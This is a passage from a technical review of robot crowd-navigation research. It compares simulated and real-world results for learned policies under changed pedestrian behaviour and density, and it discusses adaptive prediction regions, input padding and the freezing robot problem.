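| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 2% | 2.37 |
| Imitation only | 42% | 0.87 |
| Imitation, then practice in the final layers | 39% | 0.91 |
| Imitation, then supervised fine-tuning | 49% | 0.77 |
| Imitation, then practice in the added layers | 57% | 0.69 |

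Learning from scratch worked for Wang and colleagues, whose policy received a map and the positions of people. The policy that failed here had to learn to see and to drive at the same time. Pretraining seems to matter most when the robot works from camera images.

In supervised fine-tuning, the pretrained model drives around the simulator, the developers discard the runs with collisions, and the model learns to imitate the rest, so it learns nothing from its failures. With longer training, the fine-tuned model overfitted and its performance declined, while performance with reinforcement learning held steady or improved.

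The difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning almost disappeared among pedestrians in the only full comparison. The earlier July 2025 version of *From Seeing to Experiencing*, which used different training data, tested both methods on four tasks. The success rate with static obstacles was 55% after imitation, 71% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. With pedestrians, the rates were 54%, 55% and 57%.

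### NavBench-GS and its pedestrians

Most of these figures come from NavBench-GS, a benchmark the S2E team built from 26 reconstructed real places. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed scene as many soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The robot therefore sees a realistic picture even after it leaves the original camera's path. A physics simulator handles movement and collisions, and adds obstacles and walking people to the pictures.

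This makes closed-loop tests repeatable, because every model can start from the same spot in the same street. Each place comes in four versions: empty, with static obstacles, with pedestrians, and with both. A run succeeds if the robot gets within one metre of the goal and collides fewer than three times.

| Model | Empty | Obstacles | Pedestrians | Both | Collisions per run, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
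| GNM | 23% | 16% | 9% | 7% | 1.28 |
| ViNT | 28% | 13% | 7% | 8% | 1.22 |
| NoMaD | 15% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 0.68 |
| CityWalker | 66% | 43% | 56% | 37% | 1.04 |
| Hirose and colleagues' policy | 61% | 51% | 71% | 51% | 1.01 |
| S2E, imitation only | 65% | 42% | 63% | 40% | 1.61 |
| S2E with reinforcement learning | 82% | 57% | 74% | 51% | 1.50 |

The three oldest models did badly even in empty scenes, so their results among pedestrians are weak evidence of how well they handle people. They also navigate using pictures of the goal, while the other models had its coordinates.

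Reinforcement learning raised S2E's success rate among pedestrians from 63% to 74%, but collisions fell only from 1.61 to 1.50 per run. A run can count as a success even if the robot hits two people. Hirose and colleagues' policy, which learned from relabelled pavement recordings, succeeded almost as often with a third fewer collisions. For a robot that shares a pavement with children, the number of collisions is probably more important than the success rate.

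### One training distribution replaced by another

Simulation replaces the recorded training data with a distribution that a designer chose. If the simulated people always step aside, the robot earns a high reward by driving straight at them.

Wang and colleagues measured this by training the same policy in the same streets with differently controlled pedestrians. After training with social-force walkers, which made way for it, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of runs among such walkers but only 75.6% among people replayed from video. After training with replayed people, who never react, it succeeded in 93.4% of runs among social-force walkers and 91.4% among replayed people. Training with replayed people therefore worked better even when the test used social-force walkers. The advantage carried over to Arena, a separate simulator that also uses social-force walkers, where the robot succeeded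 in 81.2% of runs after training with replayed people and 58.1% after training with social-force walkers.

Replay is therefore a good answer to the objection that simulated pedestrians follow a programmer's rules, but the replayed pedestrians never respond to the robot. In a packed street, a person often gets through by edging forward until others make room. A robot can't learn this from replayed people, because they would walk straight into it.

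The objection applies even more simply to S2E, because *From Seeing to Experiencing* describes its practice streets as containing static obstacles and mentions no pedestrians. S2E's gains among moving people must then come from general skill at avoiding things. That may be enough when someone crosses slowly ahead, but a robot can't learn from static obstacles to predict where a running child will be in two seconds.

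Real-world tests show that simulated practice can transfer. In 25 real settings, each tested five times, S2E's success rate rose from 32% to 51% on a wheeled robot and from 34% to 55% on a four-legged one. Collisions fell on both. But these routes, like the practice streets, were either empty or had static obstacles. The paper covers pedestrians through demonstrations, such as one in which the robot changes course as a single person walks towards it.

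In Wang and colleagues' real-robot trials with people, the replay-trained policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of anyone. A version trained with a learned model of reactive pedestrians succeeded in 15 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people followed scripted encounters in one indoor and one outdoor scene, on routes of 8 to 10 metres.

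## Simulated crowds that rush, group or follow different rules

Wang and colleagues got a different policy when they changed the rule that moved the simulated people. Yao and colleagues studied such changes more systematically. They trained policies in one simulated crowd, then changed how the people moved while keeping the robot, the space and the number of people the same.

These policies are small networks, not foundation models. They were trained by reinforcement learning in an open square, and they receive people's positions directly instead of finding them in camera images. Their collision rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often ViNT or SocialNav would hit someone. A camera-based model might do worse because it can overlook a person, or better because it has learned from more varied crowds. Foundation models are more likely to share the policies' weakness to unfamiliar crowd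 movement than their exact collision rates. The scene's appearance stayed the same in these tests, so any extra collisions came from the way people moved, and training on many different streets doesn't obviously protect a model against that.

### One simulator and three changed crowds

The simulator, CrowdNav, places a round robot and 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre square. That is 0.14 people per square metre, less than half the average density in the older street recordings. But the simulated people are 0.6 to 1 metre wide, so they leave less room than you would expect from the density. The robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second. Starting points and goals are random, and every five time steps each person has a 50% chance of choosing a new goal. Li and colleagues, who later used the same simulator, list a time step of a quarter of a second.

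During training, the people avoid each other by the ORCA rule and ignore the robot. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 50 seconds without a collision. Yao and colleagues then tested the policies in three other crowds:

- Four of the 20 people, or 20%, could rush at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed.
- Everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA.
- People walked in cohesive groups, with little space between members.

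The table gives success and collision rates over 1,250 test runs, averaged over three training runs for each learned policy. Test runs that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision timed out. ORCA and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short path by optimisation, are conventional planners that don't use a learned policy. SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier reinforcement-learning policies. The last four rows are versions of Yao and colleagues' policy, and the "regions" are areas around people's forecast positions.

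| Controller | Training crowd | Rushing people | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% / 27.5% | 60.3% / 35.0% | 92.6% / 4.9% | 49.4% / 46.7% |
| Model predictive control | 73.8% / 25.5% | 49.8% / 49.8% | 89.8% / 10.0% | 69.1% / 29.8% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% / 10.9% | 69.7% / 30.3% | 91.3% / 8.7% | 75.7% / 24.3% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% / 13.8% | 73.2% / 26.7% | 92.5% / 7.5% | 81.8% / 18.1% |
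| No regions | 92.7% / 7.3% | 74.2% / 25.8% | 95.7% / 4.3% | 71.1% / 28.9% |
| Regions as input only | 94.1% / 5.9% | 77.0% / 23.0% | 97.4% / 2.6% | 83.1% / 16.9% |
| Regions and penalty, straight-line forecasts | 96.0% / 3.7% | 87.1% / 12.8% | 98.5% / 1.4% | 94.5% / 5.4% |
| Regions and penalty, learned forecasts | 96.9% / 2.9% | 87.2% / 12.8% | 99.0% / 1.0% | 94.1% / 5.7% |

### Rushing people caused the largest losses

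With four fast people in the crowd, SafeCrowdNav's success rate fell by 19 percentage points. The best method lost only about 10 points, but its collision rate rose more than fourfold, from 2.9% in the training crowd to 12.8%. This was the largest proportional increase of any controller in the table.

Fast people are harder to avoid even for a robot trained among them, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole loss. ORCA isn't trained on any crowd, yet its success rate also fell by 7.5 points. Training and testing a policy among the same rushing people would have shown how much unfamiliarity matters, but Yao and colleagues report no such comparison.

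*SNAP* (2026), which presents another specialised policy, also found pedestrian speed to be a major difficulty. The policy's success rate fell from 82.0% to 73.2% when the number of pedestrians rose from 10 to 16, and faster walking reduced it much more. The paper attributes this to the robot's limited view, since the policy's input covers only a 5 by 5 metre square around the robot. Someone running straight at the robot at 2 metres per second would cover the 2.5 metres from the edge of that square in 1.25 seconds.

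### A different rule made the task easier

Every learned policy did better among people who followed the social force model than in its own training crowd. These people turn more gently and keep farther apart, which probably leaves the robot more room and makes them easier to forecast. ORCA, which needs no training, also improved by almost 25 points when it controlled the robot. This is good evidence that the task itself had become easier.

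Almost every other controller also improved in this crowd, so Yao and colleagues' near-perfect results are weaker evidence than they suggest that their method adapts well to different behaviour. A distribution shift can make a task easier or harder, and testing an untrained planner alongside the learned policies helps to show whether the crowd is easier or the policy is more robust. Yao and colleagues also tested the change in only one direction. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' policy, trained among social-force walkers, did worse among people replayed from video.

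### Groups and the luck of a training run

Groups hardly affected the two versions with regions and a penalty, whose success rates stayed above 94%. The success rate of the version without regions fell from 92.7% to 71.1%. In the paper's text, the version that received regions as input falls below 76%, but the table lists 83.1% for it, so the text appears to swap this version with the one without regions.

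CrowdNav++'s average of 81.8% covers three trained copies that differed only in the random seed used in training. The standard deviation of their success rates was 0.6 points in the training crowd but 15.2 points among groups. Because the copies performed almost equally well in the familiar crowd, a developer who trained one copy and tested it only there could easily have deployed one that coped badly with groups.

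### Prediction regions that learn from their misses

Yao and colleagues' policy forecasts where each person will be over the next five steps. One version assumes that people keep their present speed and direction, while the other uses a learned predictor. The software then draws a circle, called the prediction region, around each forecast position. The circle is meant to contain the person's true position 90% of the time.

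*Conformal prediction* chooses the size of such a region from errors the predictor has already made. In its standard form, it collects those errors beforehand and needs the new situation to resemble the old one, which is exactly what a distribution shift prevents. *Adaptive conformal inference* keeps adjusting the region while the robot drives. If q is the circle's radius, the update is

q_new = q_old + γ(miss − α),

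where "miss" is 1 if the person turned out to be outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and γ sets the size of each adjustment.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, a miss widens the radius by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 metres, and a hit narrows it by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 metres. Nine hits offset one miss, so the radius tends to settle where about one forecast in ten misses. The method makes no assumptions about why people move as they do.

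Adding up the updates over T steps shows what this guarantees. For a circle that starts with radius q₀ and ends with radius q_T,

share of misses = α + (q_T − q₀) / (γT).

The second term shrinks towards zero over a long period if the radius stays within limits, but it can be large over a short encounter. If the radius grows from 0.1 to 1 metre in 40 steps, or 10 seconds, the share of misses is 0.1 + 0.9/4, or 32.5%, more than three times the 10% target.

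A large γ makes the region react quickly but also fluctuate more. Yao and colleagues therefore run three updates in parallel, with γ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and choose among them at random, favouring whichever has recently fitted the errors best. Each person has a separate region for each of the five forecast steps. The regions' measured coverage was between 90.2% and 92.3%, close to the target.

### A budget for entering the regions

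Drawing a circle doesn't keep the robot out of it. During training, the software also measures how far the robot's centre has entered a forbidden area around each person's first two forecast positions. The radius of this area is

r = r_robot + r_person + q.

A similar area surrounds the person's current position, with a fixed margin of 0.25 metres in place of q. At each step, the cost is 2.5 times the depth of the deepest intrusion in metres.

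Suppose the robot's radius is 0.2 metres, the person's is 0.4 metres and q is 0.28. The forbidden area then has a radius of 0.88 metres. If the robot's centre is 0.7 metres from the forecast position, it has intruded by 0.18 metres, which gives a cost of 0.45. The strictest limit the team tested was an average cost of 0.4 for a whole run, which this single step would exceed.

The training algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so the developer chooses how much intrusion to allow and the algorithm finds the value of λ that achieves it. In one comparison, raising the limit from 0.4 to 1.2 shortened the average successful run from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but increased collisions from 2.8% to 6.2%. The penalty applies only in training, so the deployed policy can still enter a region if it has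 learned to do so.

The penalty seems to matter more than the regions alone. Among rushing people, giving the network the size of the regions reduced collisions from 25.8% to 23.0%, and adding the penalty reduced them to 12.8%. But the penalty also covers the fixed area around each person's current position, and Yao and colleagues didn't test it with regions of constant size, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from adapting the regions and how much from keeping further away in general. Better forecasts don't explain the gain, since the straight-line version did just as well among rushing people.

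Keeping away also takes longer. In the training crowd, successful runs averaged 17.5 seconds with the best version, compared with 12.9 with the version without regions. Yao and colleagues' distance figures look wrong, because the robot would have to exceed its top speed to average 24.3 metres in that time. When Li and colleagues reran the method, the robot drove 17.1 metres on average, compared with 13.1 for CrowdNav++.

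Some of these detours may have taken the robot out of the crowd. The square has no walls, and Li and Garcke (2026) found in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* that the robot left the square in 16.1% of CrowdNav++'s successful runs and 31.8% of ORCA's. They didn't check Yao and colleagues' method, but in an example from the original paper, that policy begins by moving out of the crowd. A robot in a station corridor couldn't do this. Li and Garcke propose a version of the simulator in which crossing the boundary counts as a collision.

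### Why the regions grow too late

Adaptive conformal inference can't widen a region until the forecast has been wrong. Suppose a woman starts running, and the predictor keeps placing her 0.25 metres from where she is, with a region of radius 0.1 metres around the predicted position. With γ = 0.1, the first miss widens the radius to 0.19 metres and the second to 0.28, which is enough to include her. The two steps take half a second, and at 2 metres per second she covers a metre in that time. If she and the robot are heading straight towards each other, with the robot at full speed, the distance between them shrinks by 1.5 metres.

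Longer forecasts take longer to correct, because the software can't check a forecast of someone's position 1.25 seconds ahead until that time has passed. Each newly detected person also starts with a default region. Yao and colleagues show one person whose regions were too small at first, because the predictor had seen too little of his movement. Someone who sprints into view is particularly difficult to predict, because the software has no previous forecast errors for that person.

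Li and colleagues measured the delay in a harsher test, in which 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. They recorded how often the circular regions contained people's positions one step ahead, again with a target of 90%.

| Time into the run | Positions inside the regions | Average area of a region |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 88.0% | 0.10 m² |
| 10 seconds | 52.3% | 1.07 m² |
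| 20 seconds | 91.4% | 2.06 m² |

At 10 seconds, the regions were ten times as large as at the start, yet they missed almost half of the positions. Coverage had recovered by 20 seconds, but the average successful run lasted only 18.8 seconds. The recovery may be partly because the crossing was over by then. Li and colleagues capped the radius at 1 metre, so the regions couldn't always grow enough to meet the target.

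Yao and colleagues' method was much less robust in these crowds than in its original tests. Its success rate fell from 97.3% in the training crowd to 70.6% when people crossed the route, and to 77.4% when they merged into a narrow stream. In a third crowd, three quarters of the people sped up from 0.8 to 1.8 times their usual speed during the run. The robot succeeded in 69.8% of these runs and collided in 30.1%. The original rushing test had changed the speed of only one person in five, so the good result there applies to a fairly mild shift.

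Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of the predictor's usual errors. If people keep moving further ahead than predicted, the ellipse can grow along their path without blocking the space beside them. At 10 seconds, the ellipses contained 74.0% of positions with about half the area of the circles. The ellipses and a change in training that gave more weight to the worst runs together reduced the collision rate among crossing people from 26.8% to 21.4%. This was still far above the new policy's 2.2% collision rate in the training crowd.

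Regions can also grow too large. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that was forbidden to enter adaptive regions. During a distribution shift, the regions repeatedly grew without limit, the planner found no permissible path, and the robot reached its goal in only 20% of runs. With a bounded update, it succeeded in every run. The robot collided in 10% of runs with the unbounded update and 20% with the bounded one, but with so few trials the difference may be chance. Yao and colleagues' policy is less likely to freeze because entering a region is penalised in training but never forbidden.

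### People who ignore the robot

People ignored the robot in all three of Yao and colleagues' changed crowds, as they had in training. The team tested a change in this behaviour separately. A policy trained with people who made way for the robot collided in about half of its runs when people ignored the robot, while one trained with people who ignored the robot coped with both kinds of crowd.

The second policy even did slightly better in the crowd the first had trained for, succeeding in 99.9% of runs compared with 99.1% for the first. A robot that wrongly expects a person to ignore it only takes an unnecessary detour, but one that wrongly expects the person to step aside may hit them. Yao and colleagues give the example of someone looking at a phone while walking.

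For the same reason, other teams train or test robots among people who ignore them. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses this "ghost mode" to teach the policy to dodge people instead of relying on them to cooperate. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests robots among replayed pedestrians, who don't react to the robot, as well as reactive ones, because people may overlook a small robot or notice it too late. Most people in PeRoI's recordings also didn't change their behaviour when they passed a robot.

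A robot that never expects cooperation takes longer routes than it needs to, and prediction regions can make this worse. Suppose a woman sees the robot and steps aside. The forecast assumed she would walk straight on, so it counts as an error and her prediction region grows, even though she has made the robot's path clearer. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *Learning When to Adapt* that a prediction error doesn't always mean danger.

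Their alternative estimates whether each person is reacting to the robot. They first train Yao and colleagues' policy among people who ignore it and freeze the result. They then train a small correction among people who make way. If θ₀ stands for the cautious policy's parameters and Δθ for the correction, the robot drives with

θ = θ₀ + κΔθ,

where κ runs from 0, when the people nearby seem to be ignoring the robot, to 1, when they seem to be reacting to it. People who are close to the robot and ahead of it count most.

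The team tested this in five crowds: one where everyone reacted to the robot, one where nobody did, one where the two types were evenly mixed, one where they occupied separate areas, and one where people kept switching between the two types. On average, the robot succeeded in 96.1% of runs, 14.9 percentage points more than the version trained only among people who made way. Its paths were 16.7% shorter than those of the fully cautious version.

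The estimates are often wrong. In simulation, they were right 84.8% of the time on average, and 77.1% when people kept switching. In the crowd where nobody reacted, the estimator misclassified 12.6% of observations as cooperation, which is the more dangerous error. On PeRoI's recordings of people near a moving robot, its accuracy was 73.0%, averaged over those who avoided the robot and those who carried on, compared with 50% for guessing. The team supplied the correct labels in advance for its trials on a real robot, so the trials didn't test whether the robot could classify real people's behaviour itself.

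### Several changes at once and a memory of past mistakes

Yao and colleagues changed one kind of behaviour at a time, but a real crowd may differ from the training crowd in several ways at once. Park, Racca and colleagues (2026) combined three changes in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*. Their "wilder crowds" contained more very slow and very fast people, whose speed also changed more erratically. Some people now walked in clusters or stood in the way, and the density stayed at 0.2 people per square metre instead of averaging 0.1.

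Their robot is closer to a visual navigation model than Yao and colleagues' robot, because it uses a camera and a laser scanner in realistic simulated buildings. However, it also receives the positions of the people in view, and it still runs a specialised policy. The crowd never reacts to the robot, so people may walk into it if it blocks their path.

The basic version of this robot succeeded in 89.5% of runs without people, 76.2% of runs with the kind of crowd it had trained with, and 54.0% of runs with the changed crowd. Collisions with people, presumably averaged per run, rose from 2.67 in the familiar crowd to 3.32 in the changed one. Because all three changes were made together, the test can't show which hurt performance most.

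Park and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by giving the robot a memory of up to 512 past moments. When an outcome is much better or worse than expected, the software stores the situation and the robot's action from six steps earlier, together with a score between −1 and 1. It uses the earlier step because a memory of the collision itself would come too late to help. At each step, the robot retrieves the five most similar memories and uses them as an extra input. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but the robot can keep adding memories.

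This approach suits rare events, which have little influence in ordinary training, because a stored memory remains available until newer ones displace it.

With memories from the changed crowd, the robot succeeded in 60.0% of runs there, 6 points more than the basic version. The robot with memory also did better in the familiar crowd, succeeding in 81.3% of runs, so its success rate still fell by 21 points between the two crowds, almost as much as the basic version's 22.

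The way the robot scored its memories also affected how often it collided with people. Park and colleagues recorded 3.24 collisions when they scored events by what had actually happened, and 4.00 when they used the network's own estimate of how well things were going. The network had learned to make these estimates in the old crowd, and they were less reliable in the new one.

Scoring by outcomes has a disadvantage outside a simulator, because the robot has to hit someone before it can store the collision as a mistake. The design allows a supervisor to label near misses by hand instead. Park and colleagues report only simulated results and are preparing tests in real buildings.

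## Simulated crowds denser than in training

Park and colleagues doubled the average density of their crowd but also changed how people moved, so we can't tell from their results what crowding does by itself. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, changed only the number of people. They trained a simulated robot in a 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21 without further training. The maximum density rose from 1.78 to 2.33 people per square metre. Their policy is another small specialised network that receives people's positions directly, not a foundation model.

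Earlier simulations rarely came near these densities. Zhang and colleagues list the highest density in ten studies of learned crowd navigation. In six of them (CADRL, SARL, Frozone, SafeCrowdNav, Hyp2Nav and a study by Sigal and colleagues), the maximum was 0.10 people per square metre. DRL-VO reached 0.22 and DS-RNN 0.40. DenseCAvoid and CrowdSteer demonstrated real robots at densities above 1, but their controlled simulations stayed below 0.5 or had no reported density. Most of these simulated crowds were sparser than the older street recordings.

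### From one neighbour to seven

If people are evenly spread at a density of ρ, the expected number within r metres of the robot is

E[n(r)] = ρπr².

| People per square metre | Where this density occurs | Expected number within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Six of the ten earlier studies | 0.3 |
| 0.35 | Older street recordings, roughly | 1.1 |
| 1.22 | Zhang and colleagues' sparsest training crowd | 3.8 |
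| 1.78 | Their densest training crowd | 5.6 |
| 2.33 | Their densest test | 7.3 |

At 0.10 people per square metre, with people at random positions, two or more would be within a metre of the robot only about 4% of the time, so it can usually avoid one person and then deal with the next. With seven people that close, moving away from one can put it in another's path. The figure of seven assumes open space, but in such a small arena part of the one-metre circle around the robot often lies outside the square. The average for 21 people at random positions would be nearer 5.4.

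### Why extra people can break a learned policy

Many crowd policies need an input of fixed length, so developers give them a list with a set number of slots, one for each person. When there are fewer people than slots, the software pads the list by filling the empty slots with a constant. *HiCrowd*, for example, pads with zeros. If the training crowds never have more than 16 people, slot 17 holds the same constant throughout training.

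This becomes a problem when the software normalises the inputs. It usually rescales each input x using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training:

x′ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the padding value is a distance of 10 metres and ε is 10⁻⁸. In training, slot 17 always gives x′ = 0, so the network's weights for that slot have no effect and keep their random starting values. If a seventeenth person then appears 2 metres away, x′ jumps to −80,000. Software often clips such extreme values, but the network still multiplies a large, unfamiliar input by weights that it never learned.

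Policies that use *attention* can accept any number of people. They give each neighbour a weight and combine the information using those weights, which add up to 1. A larger crowd can therefore reduce the weight of the person who matters most. For example, if the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a person with a score of 2 among people who all score 0 gets 42% of the weight in a crowd of 11 and 27% in a crowd of 21, even though the danger is the same.

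If a policy loses points during training for each person it comes too close to, the total penalty grows with the crowd and can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The policy may then learn to hang back in the densest training scenes. The penalty no longer applies after training, so meeting a larger crowd later can't create this problem, but the policy keeps any hesitancy it learned.

### Keeping the input and reward stable

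Zhang and colleagues assign people to slots in order of distance, nearest first. They also cap the number of slots that can be filled, so the slots beyond the cap are empty in both training and testing. The policy still gets some information about everyone else from a few summaries, such as the number of people within certain distances, the average motion of those nearby and the risk from the closest few. The software limits each summary to a fixed range.

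These summaries depend on density more than the paper's term "density-invariant" suggests. One is the total number of people divided by the number of slots, which rises with crowd size. With training crowds spread evenly between 11 and 16 people, a crowd of 21 is about 4.4 standard deviations above the training mean. A newly filled slot can still cause a much larger jump.

The varied training crowds also let the normaliser and the policy adapt to a range of densities. The last change is to the reward. Zhang and colleagues define a potential Φ, which measures how good the robot's position is:

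Φ = −w × (distance to goal) − η × (cost of being close to people).

Here w sets the importance of the goal, and η shrinks as more people come near. If η were one divided by the number of neighbours, for example, the total penalty for seven people at the same distance would be no larger than for one. At each step the robot receives a reward of γΦ(next) − Φ(now), where γ is a discount factor close to 1, so it is rewarded for moving to a better position and penalised for moving to a worse one before any collision.

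### Two more people, and a collapse

Each controller made 500 test runs at every crowd size. The table gives the percentage in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. LSTM-RL receives the same inputs as the new policy but uses a network with memory and has no social reward. SARL is the attention-based policy from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*.

| Controller | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
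|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' policy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| DS-RNN | 43.6% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| Social force model | 42.6% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 29.0% |

The new policy reached its goal in over 99% of runs according to the paper's abstract, and in more than 98% at every crowd size according to its summary of findings. With 21 people, the policy therefore hit somebody and still reached its goal in roughly one run in eight.

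The abstract also claims a lead of more than 60 percentage points over other learning-based methods. The lead was that large over DS-RNN and SARL, but only 11.6 points over LSTM-RL and ORCA. DS-RNN and SARL also failed in more than half of their runs with 11 people, a crowd size they had trained on, so unfamiliar density can't be their main problem. Their decline is consistent with diluted attention, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

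ORCA is not trained, so its performance can't suffer from a mismatch with training data, yet it lost 20 points between the smallest and largest crowds. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the crowding itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran a second set of tests with parts of their own method removed, and these show the effect of unfamiliar inputs much more clearly.

| Version of the policy | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
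|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| No cap on filled slots | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| People not sorted by distance | 39.0% | 27.0% | 24.4% | 14.8% |
| Neither cap nor sorting | 39.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| No social reward | 95.8% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
| Social reward without rescaling | 97.8% | 93.2% | 91.6% | 80.4% |

Without the cap, success fell from 94.8% with 15 people to 25.4% with 17, while ORCA's success rate fell by only 5 points. Because the list is sorted, the newly filled slot holds the person farthest from the robot, who is probably the least important. The extra input caused the policy to fail, since the extra person barely changed the task. Tests with up to 16 people would not have revealed this failure.

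The results with and without the cap are identical up to 15 people, so the cap probably equals the size of the largest training crowd. If so, in the densest test the complete policy receives individual data on 16 people and information about the other five only through the summaries.

The reward made less difference. The complete version beat the one without rescaling by 6 points in the largest crowd, but results varied widely across the five random seeds, so the gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The evidence for the social reward as a whole is somewhat stronger, because the complete version beat the one without it at all three crowd sizes above the training range.

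### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also fail in a dense crowd without hitting anyone. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They considered this a mistake because a workable path typically exists.

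An obvious explanation is that the robot's forecasts are too uncertain. If each person might be almost anywhere in three seconds' time, the areas to avoid soon cover the whole floor. Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts wouldn't solve the problem, and Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) sets out why. Let c be the cost of a robot path, made up of its length and penalties for collisions. A conventional planner first forecasts the paths f₁ to fₙ of the n people and then chooses

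f_robot = the path that minimises c(f, f₁, …, fₙ).

Even if the robot could forecast perfectly where each person would walk in its absence, every added person would take up space and free none, so the robot's best available path could only stay as good or get worse. For example, three friends walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor leave no gap for the robot. They would probably move over for it, but the planner fixes their paths before it computes the robot's.

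Trautman's remedy is to forecast everyone's path together, including the robot's. The method starts with a separate probability for each path and multiplies these by a factor for every pair of people, or person and robot, at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, α is the strength of the repulsion and h sets its range. With α = 0.99, a combination of paths that puts two bodies in the same spot keeps only 1% of its probability, while a distance of 2h leaves 87%. The most likely combinations are those in which people and robot each bend their paths a little. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will make way for the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

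He tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, with a robot limited to 0.3 metres per second and overhead cameras tracking the diners. He walked nearby and stopped the robot if a collision looked imminent. He had to stop it in 63% of 126 runs with a planner that expected no cooperation, and in 19% of 108 runs with the cooperative one. However, the cooperative planner ran in less crowded conditions on average. With the other planner's mix of densities, its rate would have been about 32%, roughly half the other planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, neither planner was reliably safe, and human drivers also found it extremely difficult to steer the robot.

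A robot's performance can worsen well below the crowd density at which it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while robots began to stop completely only at 0.55. The paper attributes this to robots' assumption that a person's willingness to make room stays constant. For example, a man who walks down the middle of an open room will keep to one side at a doorway wide enough for two, but a robot that expects him to stay in the middle will wait or swerve unnecessarily. The evidence for this explanation is a single illustrative case, which shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

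### ORCA's collisions and timeouts

ORCA assumes cooperation but can still get stuck. Each neighbour rules out some of the robot's possible velocities, and in a dense crowd there may be none left that avoids everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that ORCA froze more as density increased, while their policy spent less than 1% of its time almost stationary.

*HiCrowd* shows that ORCA's failures depend on whether simulated people react to the robot. In crowds based on real street recordings, ORCA had no collisions when people reacted, but it ran out of time in 23% of runs. When people replayed their recorded paths and ignored the robot, it collided in 26% of runs and timed out in another 13%. ORCA therefore relied on people also avoiding the robot to prevent collisions in the first test.

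The robot lost most of its time in the reactive crowd to detours. It was stationary for only 1.3% of time steps, but its average path was 40 metres long, compared with 19 metres for HiCrowd's own method. Counting only complete stops would miss these detours, which are part of the freezing problem.

### Why stopping may be dangerous

A robot that stops in a dense flow of people becomes an obstacle. If people walk at 1 metre per second with one person per square metre, about 30 people a minute will reach a stationary robot half a metre wide (1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 per second). The first may see it in time, but those behind can't see it until the person in front steps aside. Someone could easily trip over a knee-high robot, and in a packed crowd the people following have little room to avoid a fall.

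This is an inference from how crowds move, not a finding from recorded accidents. Researchers do recognise a milder version of the problem. Sun and colleagues warn that overcautious robots can disrupt the rhythm of a crowd. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), the robot steers away from zones where it might freeze or get in people's way, before it is trapped.

Simulated crowds probably understate the danger of a robot stopping, because the simulated pedestrians are usually given the robot's position even when other people would block their view of it, and they don't trip over it.

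Moving with the crowd may be safer than stopping or pushing through. If people walk at 1.3 metres per second and the robot travels in the same direction at 1 metre per second, they approach it at only 0.3 metres per second. HiCrowd's training rewards the robot for matching the speed and direction of a nearby group. In 20 museum trials, often with around 10 people to get past, the team saw no collisions or freezing. But a supervisor held the robot's handle throughout, which may have led visitors to treat the pair like any other pedestrian.

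### What a small arena can't test

The runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were very short, since two random points in a 3-metre square are on average about 1.6 metres apart. If the robot had an independent 13.6% chance of failing in each 1.6 metres, it would complete 16 metres without a failure only 23% of the time.

The simulated people must also be fairly small. If they were about 0.8 metres wide, as in Yao and colleagues' simulator, 21 of them would cover 10.6 square metres, more than the area of the whole arena. Trautman describes a crowd of only one person per square metre in the dining hall as shoulder-to-shoulder. Reaching 2.33 people per square metre in this simulator therefore doesn't show that the robot could cope with a real crowd at that density, or even at half of it.

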